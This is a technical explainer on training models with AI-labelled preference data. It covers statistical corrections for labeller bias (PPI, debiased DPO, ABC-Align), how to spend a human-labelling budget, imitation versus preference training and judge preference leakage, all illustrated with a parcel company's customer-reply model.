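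Simply adding the staff's labels to the training set barely changes how often the longer reply is preferred. In the combined set, the longer reply is preferred in (7,000 + 290)/10,500 of the pairs, or 69.4%, compared with 70% in the AI labels alone. The company would need as many human labels as AI labels to get halfway from 70% to the staff's 58%. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* warns that mixing in a few human labels doesn't generally correct a labeller's bias and may reinforce it.

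The 500 pairs are more useful for measuring GPT-3.5's error, because they show both verdicts on the same replies.

### Subtracting the measured error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the AI labeller's average on the large set and corrects it by the error measured on the small one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate as

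$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI only}} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs with only an AI label and $n$ is the number of audited pairs. In this example, $s$ is 1 if the staff chose the longer reply and 0 if they didn't, and $\tilde s$ records GPT-3.5's choice in the same way. The result is 0.70 + (0.58 − 0.71) = 0.57, so the company estimates that its staff would pick the longer reply in 57% of pairs.

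The staff's own 58% was already an unbiased estimate. What GPT-3.5 adds is precision, and how much it adds depends on how closely its verdicts follow the staff's. Suppose the two disagree on 21% of the audited pairs:

| | GPT-3.5 picks longer | GPT-3.5 picks shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pick longer | 270 | 20 | 290 |
| Staff pick shorter | 85 | 125 | 210 |
| Total | 355 | 145 | 500 |

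The variance of the estimate, which measures its random error, is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s - s)}{n} = \frac{0.21}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.21 - 0.13^2}{500} \approx 0.00041$$

A single human label has a variance of 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244, so an estimate from human labels alone would need about 600 of them to reach a variance of 0.00041. Adding GPT-3.5's 10,000 labels therefore reduced the variance about as much as adding 100 more human labels would have.

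A weighted version does better:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = 0.58 + \lambda\,(0.70 - 0.71)$$

GPT-3.5 favoured the longer reply slightly more often in the audited pairs than in the large set. This suggests that the audited sample happened to contain a few too many pairs in which the longer reply wins, so the staff's 58% is probably a little high. The weight $\lambda$ sets how far to adjust it. Simple PPI uses $\lambda = 1$, which trusts GPT-3.5 too much here. The best value is

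$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)} \approx 0.59$$

where the covariance measures how far the two sets of verdicts rise and fall together.

| Estimate | Result | 95% margin | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's 10,000 labels alone | 70% | ±0.9 points | none, because it is biased |
| Staff's 500 labels alone | 58% | ±4.3 points | 500 |
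| Simple correction | 57% | ±4.0 points | about 600 |
| Weighted correction | 57.4% | ±3.6 points | about 730 |

GPT-3.5's own figure has the smallest margin and is 13 points out.

### Why the saving is limited

Adding more AI labels would hardly help here. As their number grows, the gain from weighted PPI approaches a ceiling of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the AI and human verdicts. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.33 and the ceiling is 1.49, so even with unlimited AI labels, the 500 human labels would be worth only about 744 used alone. Another 90,000 GPT-3.5 labels would increase this equivalent number of human labels by about 15. Doubling the audit to 1,000 pairs would increase it to about 1,420.

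Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat weighted PPI when the scores are yes-or-no and both samples are random. They also bound the correlation when a model judges another model that is at least as good. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model is right, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5. The ceiling is then two, so AI labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

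For example, suppose the manager would accept 85% of the small model's replies, and GPT-3.5's verdicts match the manager's on 80%. With 500 of the manager's verdicts, PPI can estimate the small model's score no more precisely than 1,000 of the manager's verdicts would alone. The theorem doesn't apply to the length example, because the 79% agreement is higher than the 58% being estimated, but the correlation in that example is low enough to keep the saving in labels below a factor of two.

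The possible savings in human labels are larger when the judge is clearly better than the model it judges. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. People usually hope for this when a strong model labels a small one's replies, but it was rare in the researchers' tests on models from 2024 and earlier. With yes-or-no scores, savings exceeded a factor of two only when the leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, on multiple-choice questions. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, savings were always below a factor of two.

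High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If the manager accepts 90% of replies and GPT-3.5 approves 90% at random, they agree on 82% of replies, but the correlation is zero and GPT-3.5's labels save nothing. A company should calculate the correlation from its audit before paying for more AI labels.

Dorner and colleagues consistently needed slightly fewer human labels when they used soft labels, meaning the probability the judge gave each answer, instead of a yes or no. Correcting with very few human labels can give a worse estimate than using those labels alone. Frankel and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Mani and colleagues that this can happen with weighted PPI unless the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels is high enough for the number of human labels.

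### Putting the correction into the DPO loss

PPI corrects an average, but it can't say which of the 10,000 labels are wrong. Debiased DPO (DDPO), which *A Statistical Framework* introduced in February 2026, makes the same subtraction in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI only}} \ell(\tilde z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} w_j\,\big[\ell(\tilde z_j) - \ell(z_j)\big]$$

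- $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary DPO loss on one pair when its label is $z$. The AI's label is $\tilde z$ and the human's is $z$.
- The first sum is DPO on the AI-labelled pairs, with any bias they contain.
- The bracket is the extra loss on an audited pair from using the AI's label instead of the human's. Averaged over the audit, it estimates how much the bias has distorted the first sum.
- The weight $w_j$ allows for audited responses that came from a different source than the training responses. It is the probability that the training source would write the two responses, divided by the probability that the audit's source would. If the company draws its audit at random from the training pairs, every weight is 1.

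The bracket is zero when the two labels agree, and when they disagree it simplifies to the margin $m_j$, which is the tuned model's implied reward for the reply the human chose minus its implied reward for the other reply. Subtracting this margin pushes the model toward the human's choice.

In the length example, let $m$ again be the margin in favour of the longer reply. Ordinary DPO on GPT-3.5's labels would settle where $\sigma(m)$ is 70%, by the slope calculation used earlier for wordy replies. The correction adds 0.71 − 0.58 = 0.13 to the slope, which moves the optimum to 57%, the same as the simple PPI estimate. Pooling all the labels would have put the optimum at 69.4%.

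DDPO corrects the model toward the staff's preferences, including any biases they have. If the staff favour longer replies for no good reason, DDPO keeps that preference, whereas BA-DPO would remove it once someone declared length a bias.

With this correction, the model could also keep lowering the loss by memorising the disagreements in the audit, without learning anything general. In ordinary DPO, the gradient from a pair shrinks as the model learns it, but the gradient from one of these disagreements doesn't, because the loss keeps falling as $m_j$ grows. With 500 audited pairs and 10,000 others, each audited pair also counts 20 times as much as an ordinary one. I would therefore stop training as soon as accuracy on separate human-labelled pairs stops rising.

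The researchers' error bound includes a term that grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the AI and the humans disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. Dividing the disagreement rate by four therefore reduces this term as much as collecting four times as many human labels. Improving the labelling prompt to reduce disagreement may cost less than collecting the extra labels.

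### What the DDPO experiments tested

For the main experiments, the researchers took datasets with labels they treated as true, reversed 40% of the labels at random, and restored the true label on 20% of the pairs. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO on the same mixture and with DPO on all the true labels. For the sentiment task, they trained a very small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The table gives win rates against the starting model for sentiment and against reference responses for the other tasks. Where the researchers tested two temperatures, the table shows results for the lower one.

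| Task | DPO on the mixture | DDPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, with a weak model's real errors | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These are large gains, but the first three rows don't test the problem that DDPO is meant to solve. Random reversals weaken a preference without changing its direction, so DDPO only had to restore its strength. On the sentiment task, the "human" labels also came from GPT-4o-mini rather than people, so there was no directional bias to correct.

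The last row comes closer because its biased labels came from a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose mistakes are unlikely to be purely random. The larger Qwen3-30B stood in for people, and the two models agreed on 62% of pairs. DDPO closed about 60% of the gap between the mixture and the true labels, compared with 77% to 92% in the other rows. However, nobody measured which biases the small model had, and Qwen3-30B also judged the results.

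None of the experiments included a model trained only on the true labels for the 20%, so we can't tell how much the AI labels contributed, or whether the company would do just as well to discard them.

The same paper offers a second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), which doesn't assume that each response has a hidden reward and is meant for cases where the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly. During training, the tuned model writes new responses, and the AI labeller estimates how often they beat the reference model's. The method subtracts the labeller's error as measured on the human-labelled pairs. In theory this is more robust, because the remaining error depends on the product of the labeller's error and the error in modelling where the audited responses came from, and that product is small if either error is small.

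DIPO beat its uncorrected counterpart in every test, with a win rate of 87.4% against 79.9% on sentiment. But an older, simpler version of the method, which trains on fixed pairs without correction, had a higher win rate than DIPO in four of seven comparisons. DDPO is more practical for a company with a fixed set of pairs.

### Accepting some bias

PPI and DDPO remove all of the labeller's bias on average. When there are few human labels, this makes each training step erratic, because the correction is estimated from a handful of disagreements between the human and model labels. Frankel and colleagues' method, ABC-Align, leaves some bias in place when that reduces the total error.

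It combines three gradients at each step. $g_H$ comes from the human labels on the audited pairs, $g_A$ from the AI labels on those same pairs, and $G_A$ from the AI labels on the other pairs:

$$\hat g = a\,g_H + b\,G_A + (1 - a - b)\,g_A$$

Setting $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ gives training on AI labels alone. Setting both to 1 gives the full correction, $G_A + (g_H - g_A)$. The bias that remains is $(1-a)$ times the labeller's bias, whatever the value of $b$. When AI labels are plentiful, the best weight on the human labels is

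$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

$B$ is the size of the consistent difference between the gradient from AI labels and the true gradient, and $n$ is the number of human-labelled pairs in the step. $S$ is the part of the human-label gradient's variance that can't be predicted from the AI labels: $S = \sigma^2 - C^2/\sigma_f^2$, where $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the gradients from human and AI labels, and $C$ is their covariance on the same pairs. So $S/n$ is the random error that an unbiased correction can't remove, however many AI labels there are.

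With $S/n = 0.04$, the weight and the expected squared errors are:

| | Small bias ($B^2 = 0.01$) | Large bias ($B^2 = 0.16$) |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on human labels, $a^*$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Error with AI labels alone | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Error with the best unbiased correction | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Error with $a^*$ | 0.008 | 0.032 |

When the labeller's bias is small, the full correction is four times worse than no correction. The compromise beats both.

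The same algebra applies to the share of longer replies. With a bias of 13 points and 500 audited pairs, $a^*$ is 0.98, so there is almost no reason to accept any bias. With ten audited pairs, $a^*$ would be about 0.5. Training steps are often closer to the ten-pair case because each uses only a small batch.

However, the bias left in each step doesn't average out over training. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that this sets a minimum on the method's error, and describe a variant that gradually removes it.

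Nobody knows $B$ or $S$ in advance, so ABC-Align adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training. For offline training such as DPO, it uses combined gradients that take little more computation than those for ordinary training on the pooled labels.

### How well ABC-Align worked

Frankel and colleagues compared four ways of training a reward model when people had labelled only part of the data: human labels alone, all labels pooled, PP-SSL (an earlier method that applies PPI to the gradient and stays unbiased) and ABC-Align. In the hardest setting, 1% of the pairs had human labels and 20% of the AI labels were random errors. The reward model trained with ABC-Align predicted 77% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for human labels alone.

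Those AI errors were random again, but another test used real reward models as labellers. Their disagreements with people were concentrated on features such as wordiness and formatting. Here 5% of the pairs had human labels:

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Human labels alone | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
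| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Once agreement fell to 66%, pooling did worse than human labels alone, while both correction methods still helped. This is the best evidence so far that correction works on directional bias.

In the last row, ABC-Align gained five points from an untrained labeller. This is surprising because the labeller agrees with people only half the time, so its labels shouldn't contain any information about their preferences. With 2,000 test pairs, the gain is too large to be explained by the test sample. The extra gradients may merely have steadied the training. If so, some of the gain in the other rows may have the same cause and have little to do with the information in the labels.

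For DPO, the researchers tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, with 10% of the AI labels reversed at random. When 5% of the pairs kept their original labels, held-out accuracy was 72% for ABC-Align, 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for pooling and 64% for the original labels alone. Using 30% raised ABC-Align to 75% and the original labels alone to 68%. The "human" labels in this test are GPT-4's, because UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's scores. Accuracy here measures whether the tuned model ranks existing responses correctly, so it doesn't show that the model writes better ones.

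ABC-Align also did best in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where a check of the final answer replaced human labels. The model trained with it solved 72.1% of the test problems when 5% of the training prompts had that check and 75.2% when 30% did, about two points ahead of PP-SSL.

### Choosing which pairs people label

So far the audited pairs have been a random sample. A company might instead have its staff check the pairs that GPT-3.5 probably got wrong. Frankel and colleagues cite hybrid pipelines, including one by Miranda and colleagues (2024), that divide pairs between people and a model to make the most of a fixed budget for human labelling.

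One way to choose which pairs people should label is by how much information each label would give the reward model. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, this information is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the square of the difference between the two responses' features, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. With the rewards used earlier, polite beats neutral 73% of the time and polite beats rude 95% of the time. If the replies in both pairs differed by the same amount, a label on the first pair would carry about four times as much information. The survey also covers how to choose annotators, since an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others. For instance, the manager might label the pairs about refunds, and an experienced agent the pairs about tone.

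*RLTHF* (2025) looks for probable mistakes instead. It trains a reward model on the AI labels and finds pairs whose labels conflict with the pattern the model has learned. It automatically reverses the labels that conflict most clearly and has people review labels, starting with the next most doubtful ones.

This should work well when most labels are right and the mistakes are scattered, but it could make a systematic bias worse. If GPT-3.5 nearly always prefers the warm reply, the reward model will learn to score warm replies higher. The few pairs in which GPT-3.5 chose the plain reply because the warm one gave a false delivery date would then look like mistakes, and *RLTHF* might reverse some of the only labels that were right about the date. The company should have a person check a sample of the pairs before it reverses any labels automatically.

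A router can also choose among several kinds of labeller. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) covers labelling by an online shop's written rules. For each item, the router estimates whether a model's quick answer will be good enough, whether step-by-step reasoning would help, or whether both are unreliable and a person should decide. The researchers tested it on one shop's workflow and treated the human reviewers as always right. That assumption is more reasonable when labellers apply a rule, such as a refund limit, than when they choose the better of two apologies.

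In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verified fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, and an automatic process selected tens of millions more. The team credits most of the improvement to the human work, which covered about 2% of the data. Yet the largest gains came in the automatic stage, so the human labels seem to have mattered mostly by guiding the automatic selection. Adding 12 million unselected pairs brought almost no gain. Each human label cost 10 to 70 cents.

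### Targeted labels can distort the correction

A company that sends doubtful pairs to its staff for labelling can't treat those pairs as a random sample of all its pairs. Suppose GPT-3.5's verdict changes with the order of the replies on 2,000 of 10,000 pairs. It favours longer replies by 30 points more than the staff do on these unstable pairs, and by 5 points more on the other 8,000. Its average bias across all the pairs is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points, but the company would estimate 30 points if it used only the unstable pairs.

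If the staff label 300 unstable pairs and 200 stable ones, the plain average over those 500 is 20 points, and subtracting it would correct by twice as much as needed. Recording each pair's chance of selection and dividing its contribution by that chance fixes this. An unstable pair had a 15% chance and a stable one 2.5%, so each stable pair should count six times as much as an unstable one. Every pair needs some chance of selection, or the correction will miss errors in the pairs that could not be selected.

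Even with the right weights, heavy targeting can make the measurement worse. Suppose GPT-3.5 and the staff disagree on 40% of the unstable pairs and 10% of the stable ones. The variance of the estimated bias is then:

| How the staff's 500 labels are divided | Variance of the estimated bias | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.00030 | about 80 |
| 154 unstable, 346 stable (the best split) | 0.00026 | about 96 |
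| 300 unstable, 200 stable | 0.00035 | about 140 |

Targeting finds 60 more wrong labels than random sampling, out of about 1,600. Fixing those 60 hardly changes the dataset, while a good estimate of the bias improves the correction for all 10,000 pairs. With a small budget, most of the human labels should therefore go to estimating the bias.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the parcel company can afford 1,000 human labels. I would spend them like this:

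1. Use a script for anything a record can settle. It can compare each delivery date with the tracking record and correct the labels on pairs where only one reply has the right date. This uses none of the budget.
2. Have the staff label 500 randomly chosen pairs, with more from the polite-over-neutral group and a record of each pair's chance of selection. Calculate the correlation with GPT-3.5's labels and check whether its errors lean toward length, warmth or anything else.
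3. If the errors lean one way, try to fix the labelling prompt first. Test each new prompt on other pairs, then relabel everything with the final version, including the 500. The staff's labels remain valid because the replies haven't changed.
4. Spend 250 labels on rare faults that would be costly, such as promising a refund that the policy doesn't allow. If a fault appears in 2% of pairs, the random sample contains only about ten examples, too few to correct it reliably.
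5. Keep the last 250 labels, on randomly chosen pairs from other emails, out of training altogether.

The company can then train one model on the human labels alone, one on the pooled labels and one with DDPO or ABC-Align, and compare their accuracy on the 250 reserved pairs. ABC-Align makes more sense if the remaining bias is small or the budget covers only a few dozen human labels. If GPT-3.5's remaining errors aren't biased in any direction, ordinary DPO on its labels may be good enough. If the model trained on human labels alone does as well as the others, the company can leave out GPT-3.5's labels.

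## Training on the labels and checking the tuned model

The parcel company can now train its small model. The audit showed how well GPT-3.5 labels existing replies, but customers will read new replies written by the tuned model, so the company has to test those too.

### Model labels against human labels

In an early direct comparison in 2023, Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small PaLM 2 model on human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2, then had people rank the outputs.

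| Which response people preferred | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-label model over the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human-label model over the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI-label model over the human-label model | 50% | 52% |

The two sources of labels were statistically indistinguishable on both tasks. For harmlessness, people rated each response separately, because many pairs were equally safe. They judged 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on AI labels, compared with 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model.

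Both trained models wrote longer responses than the starting model. They still won after the researchers adjusted for length, but on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither improved meaningfully after that adjustment.

The labeller didn't have to be larger than the tuned model. People preferred the trained model's summaries 68% of the time with a labeller of equal size and 71% with a larger one, a difference that could be chance. In another test, on helpful dialogue, the starting model scored the responses during training, and people preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time. Combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone.

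Lee and colleagues warn that a labeller's biases can pass into the tuned model and become stronger. They call for extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they think human experts trained to label according to strict policies should be the standard. Late parcels are a low-stakes case, but the warning would apply if the company used the same method to answer job applicants.

### How much of the gain came from the judge

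A strong model can also write answers for the small model to imitate. Sharma and colleagues found that imitating GPT-4's answers worked at least as well as first imitating GPT-3.5's answers and then training on GPT-4's preferences.

Each of their preference pairs contained one answer from the model that wrote the examples and one from the partly trained model.

When GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and judged the pairs, the preference stage added little or nothing. The researchers got a similar result with Claude in place of GPT-4. This is surprising because the model that supplied the training preferences also marked the test, which should have favoured the preference stage.

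They illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between its own answers improves the student, but it still does worse than a student that copies the teacher, because the pairs it learns from contain hardly any good answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because training Llama 7B on pairs built from the answers of Mistral 7B, a better model, raised its win rate only from 45.0% to 47.6%. Mistral reached 68.5% even when trained on pairs built from Llama's answers.

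The researchers make the "limited claim" that replacing the human labeller with a language model may not be the best use of that model. They don't extend this claim to human feedback, because people can recognise a detailed answer even when they lack the patience or knowledge to write one. For a language model, comparing two answers can take more compute than writing one, since it has to read both.

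*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) partly explains the result. It predicts that DPO approximates imitation of the chosen responses when those are fixed and the rejected ones come from the model in training. Sharma and colleagues' pairs were close to this case. GPT-4 was both writer and judge, so the chosen answer was presumably GPT-4's in most pairs, and DPO would largely have repeated the imitation stage.

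*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* seems to show the opposite. Preference training with a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen ones improved an 8-billion-parameter model more than imitating a 72-billion-parameter model's answers did. But the 8-billion-parameter model had already been trained to imitate strong answers, including some from GPT-4o, so it probably had less left to learn from imitation. Using stronger models for both answers in a pair didn't always help either. Training on pairs that ranked the 72-billion-parameter model's answers above those of 32- or 14-billion-parameter models from the same family made the tuned model worse.

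Pairs from two fixed models also gave poor results in another study. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained six models on judged pairs of answers from many models, and all six improved on average. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer, three of the six got worse, and the other three stayed level or gained much less.

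They blame habits that reveal the writer. If the writer of the chosen answers uses a feature with probability $p_c$ and the writer of the rejected ones with probability $p_r$, a model that looks only at that feature can predict the label with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If bullet points appear in 70% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones, a model can identify the chosen answer about 70% of the time from bullet points alone, guessing when both or neither answer has them. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this. The tuned models separated chosen from rejected answers better on single-pair data than on judged data, even though their benchmark scores were lower, so a company can't use accuracy on the training pairs to test the tuned model. Adding more writers, even without a judge, partly fixed the problem for most models.

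### When to imitate and when to use preferences

A short calculation shows why a weak student should start with imitation. Suppose a good reply is warm and gives the right date, and the small model writes one with probability $p$. The company samples two replies to each of $N$ emails. The expected number of pairs with one good reply and one bad one is

$$2p(1-p)N$$

| Small model's replies that are good | Useful pairs from 10,000 emails |
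|---|---|
| 0.2% | 40 |
| 5% | 950 |
| 50% | 5,000 |
| 95% | 950 |

If the model being tuned writes good replies only 0.2% of the time, almost every preference pair compares two bad replies. If a strong model writes good replies 80% of the time, training on its replies is the better choice, because 10,000 of them would include about 8,000 good examples to imitate.

However, a small model that imitated the strong model perfectly would also write bad replies 20% of the time. Training on preferences can bring the small model below that rate, because the labeller only has to recognise the better reply rather than write it. For this to work, the labeller must be right on more than half of the useful pairs, and its mistakes must not consistently favour one kind of bad reply.

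*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) supports using imitation before DPO for mathematics. The study compared training students to imitate a teacher's correct answers with using DPO to train them to prefer those answers to incorrect ones. DPO did better for most students but failed for those that had given the correct answers a low probability before training. DPO worked for those students when they were trained by imitation first. For the others, adding the imitation stage changed scores on a mathematics benchmark by at most three points in either direction.

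The parcel company can read 200 of the small model's untrained replies to estimate $p$. If it finds only one or two good ones, it should first train the model to imitate replies that a script has checked against the tracking records. If it finds 80, it can train on preferences without this step. Imitation is also safer if GPT-3.5 writes better replies than the small model but chooses badly between two replies.

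### People can prefer a model that is wrong more often

In the HRLAIF study by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5's labels were weak on multiple-choice questions and mathematics, and only 57% were correct on a mixed group of reasoning, reading and summary tasks.

The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on these labels. Evaluators then judged pairs of answers to 240 new prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. They chose the better answer in each pair and separately marked whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

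| Model | Satisfactory answers | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | |
| Basic AI labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Basic AI labels, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Basic AI labels, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| HRLAIF, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

By the middle of training, evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model but found fewer of its answers satisfactory. It won mainly by adding detail and improving the style of answers that were already acceptable. The added detail also introduced new mistakes. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical poem, the starting model gave only the line, while the trained model went on to describe the poem inaccurately.

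On its own, the fall from 151 satisfactory answers to 140 could be chance, but the number then fell further, to 131. The average score on four benchmarks also dropped, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps. With basic AI labels, satisfaction fell most on classification and on extracting information, by 15 points each. That is a difference of only three prompts in each category, too few to tell which tasks were affected most.

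HRLAIF, the version with reference answers, also added training against harmful answers. It kept the benchmark average at 47.3 after the same number of steps. Its gain of five satisfactory answers over the starting model could easily be chance. Although the mathematics labels had become much more accurate, all three models gave satisfactory answers to 25% of mathematics prompts. Better labels seem to have done more to prevent damage than to add new skills.

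### How much agreement training needs

Large differences in label agreement sometimes make little difference to the tuned model. In Lee and colleagues' study, the labeller that was the same size as the tuned model agreed with people about 15 percentage points less often than the large labeller did, yet the models trained on the two sets of labels did almost equally well against the starting model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* ranked the responses in each pair by the size of the model that wrote them, then had GPT-4o relabel the pairs. The two sets of labels differed on about one pair in five, but the models trained on them averaged 62.9 and 63.4 on 11 benchmarks.

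*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) examined this in a physics simulation where a two-legged figure learns to stand, walk or run. The synthetic labeller was the task's own scoring function, not a language model, and it always labelled the higher-scoring movement as better. Fifty people also compared each pair of movements, and the majority answer became the human label.

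After the first round of labelling, the researchers trained a controller on each set of labels and divided its score by the score of a controller trained directly on the scoring function.

| Task | Matching labels | Score with human labels | Score with synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The results were most similar for running, which had the least agreement, and differed most for walking, which had the most. The researchers suggest that human labels did better because people could call a tie, whereas the scoring function never produced one.

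Controllers trained on synthetic labels and those trained on human labels performed similarly through ten rounds of labelling, then diverged. Over the remaining steps, the standing controllers averaged 0.96 with synthetic labels and 0.61 with human ones. The test favours the synthetic labels, because the function that produced them also scored the results. The study therefore shows that similar performance is possible without high agreement, but not that agreement is unimportant. Lee and colleagues trained two models on labels that matched human choices to different degrees, and the closer match produced a significantly better model.

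The type of disagreement probably explains much of this. A wrong label does little harm when the two replies are nearly equal, but in the HRLAIF study GPT-3.5 tended to err by choosing detailed answers over correct ones.

Metcalf and colleagues also found that keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most could make results worse. For walking, the score was 0.56 with the 100 most agreed-upon pairs and 0.87 with 100 random ones. Unanimous labels may therefore not make the best training set for the parcel company.

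### Judges favour models trained on their relatives' data

GPT-3.5 may score the small model's replies too highly because the small model learned from GPT-3.5. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage*. It differs from self-preference because the judge is scoring another model's text.

The researchers distinguish three relationships between the model that produced the training data and the judge. The two can be the same model, one can have learned from the other, or they can belong to the same model family.

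In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of a small model imitated each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the copies against one another. For two large models A and B, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w_{AA} - \bar w_A}{\bar w_A} + \frac{w_{BB} - \bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right]$$

Here $w_{AB}$ is the win rate that judge B gives to A's student, and $\bar w_A$ is the average of $w_{AA}$ and $w_{AB}$. If each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, the score is 24%. A score of zero means that, on average, the judges don't favour their own students.

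The researchers then varied the relationship, using GPT and Gemini models as the two sides and Mistral 7B as the student. These are averages over two benchmarks:

| Relationship between data writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

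The 23.6% comes from students trained to imitate a large model's answers. When the large models only labelled pairs of the student's own answers, and the student trained on those labels with DPO, the score was 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47%. If the parcel company uses GPT-3.5 only as a judge, it should expect the smaller effect. If it trains its model to imitate GPT-3.5's replies, or uses them as the chosen side of each pair, the effect will probably be closer to 23.6%.

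Not every pair of judges showed leakage. GPT-4o and Llama produced a score near zero with both student models. The score measures only how much two judges differ, so a low value doesn't show that either one agrees with people. The two could still have the same preferences and both overrate both students.

The judges could barely recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which student had written an answer 82% of the time. Style seems to account for part of the effect. In a later test with GPT and Gemini judges, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style.

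Warning the judge about the bias didn't help. On pairs that people had also judged, the researchers measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points without correction and 18.3 with a warning in the prompt. Adjusting the scores with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

### How a judge's taste for brevity shortened the replies

A November 2026 experiment shows that testing a judge before using it doesn't remove this problem. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a very small Chinese model (0.6 billion parameters) write less like a machine, with fewer stock phrases and repetitions. The judge that supplied the labels, GLM-5.3-Flash, first had to pass a test on 16 pairs with known answers, and it got all 16 right.

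The small model wrote eight short essays for each of 32 prompts. Two separate runs of the judge compared pairs of these essays in opposite orders, and Qian kept only the pairs on which the two runs agreed. That left 240 pairs for training and 67 from eight other prompts for testing.

The best result came from an earlier run on just 89 pairs. The judge compared that model with the starting model 24 times, giving it 18 wins, two losses and four ties. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rate is

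$$\frac{18 + 0.5 \times 4}{24} = 0.833$$

with a 95% interval of 0.708 to 0.938. Repetition disappeared almost completely. But the 24 comparisons cover only eight prompts, so they aren't fully independent, and the judge that marked them also supplied the training labels.

Training on all 240 pairs made the model worse. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, but the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 75. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs, and DPO amplified that preference, as it had amplified wordiness in the earlier example. Some of the preference may have been justified, because a shorter essay has less room for repetition. Even when Qian trained only on pairs whose essays differed in length by at most 30 characters, the model's essays still became shorter, because the conversational style that the judge liked also tends to be brief.

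Adding an imitation term to the loss helped:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{w}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The new term rewards the tuned model for keeping the chosen essay's probability high. Here $|y_w|$ is the essay's length, and $w$ sets the term's strength. At $w = 0.3$, the model lost its improved style. At $w = 0.1$, it kept the style and had a win rate of 0.771. In the measurements with identical settings for every model, its median length was 156 characters, twice the collapsed length but only slightly more than the 89-pair model's 151.

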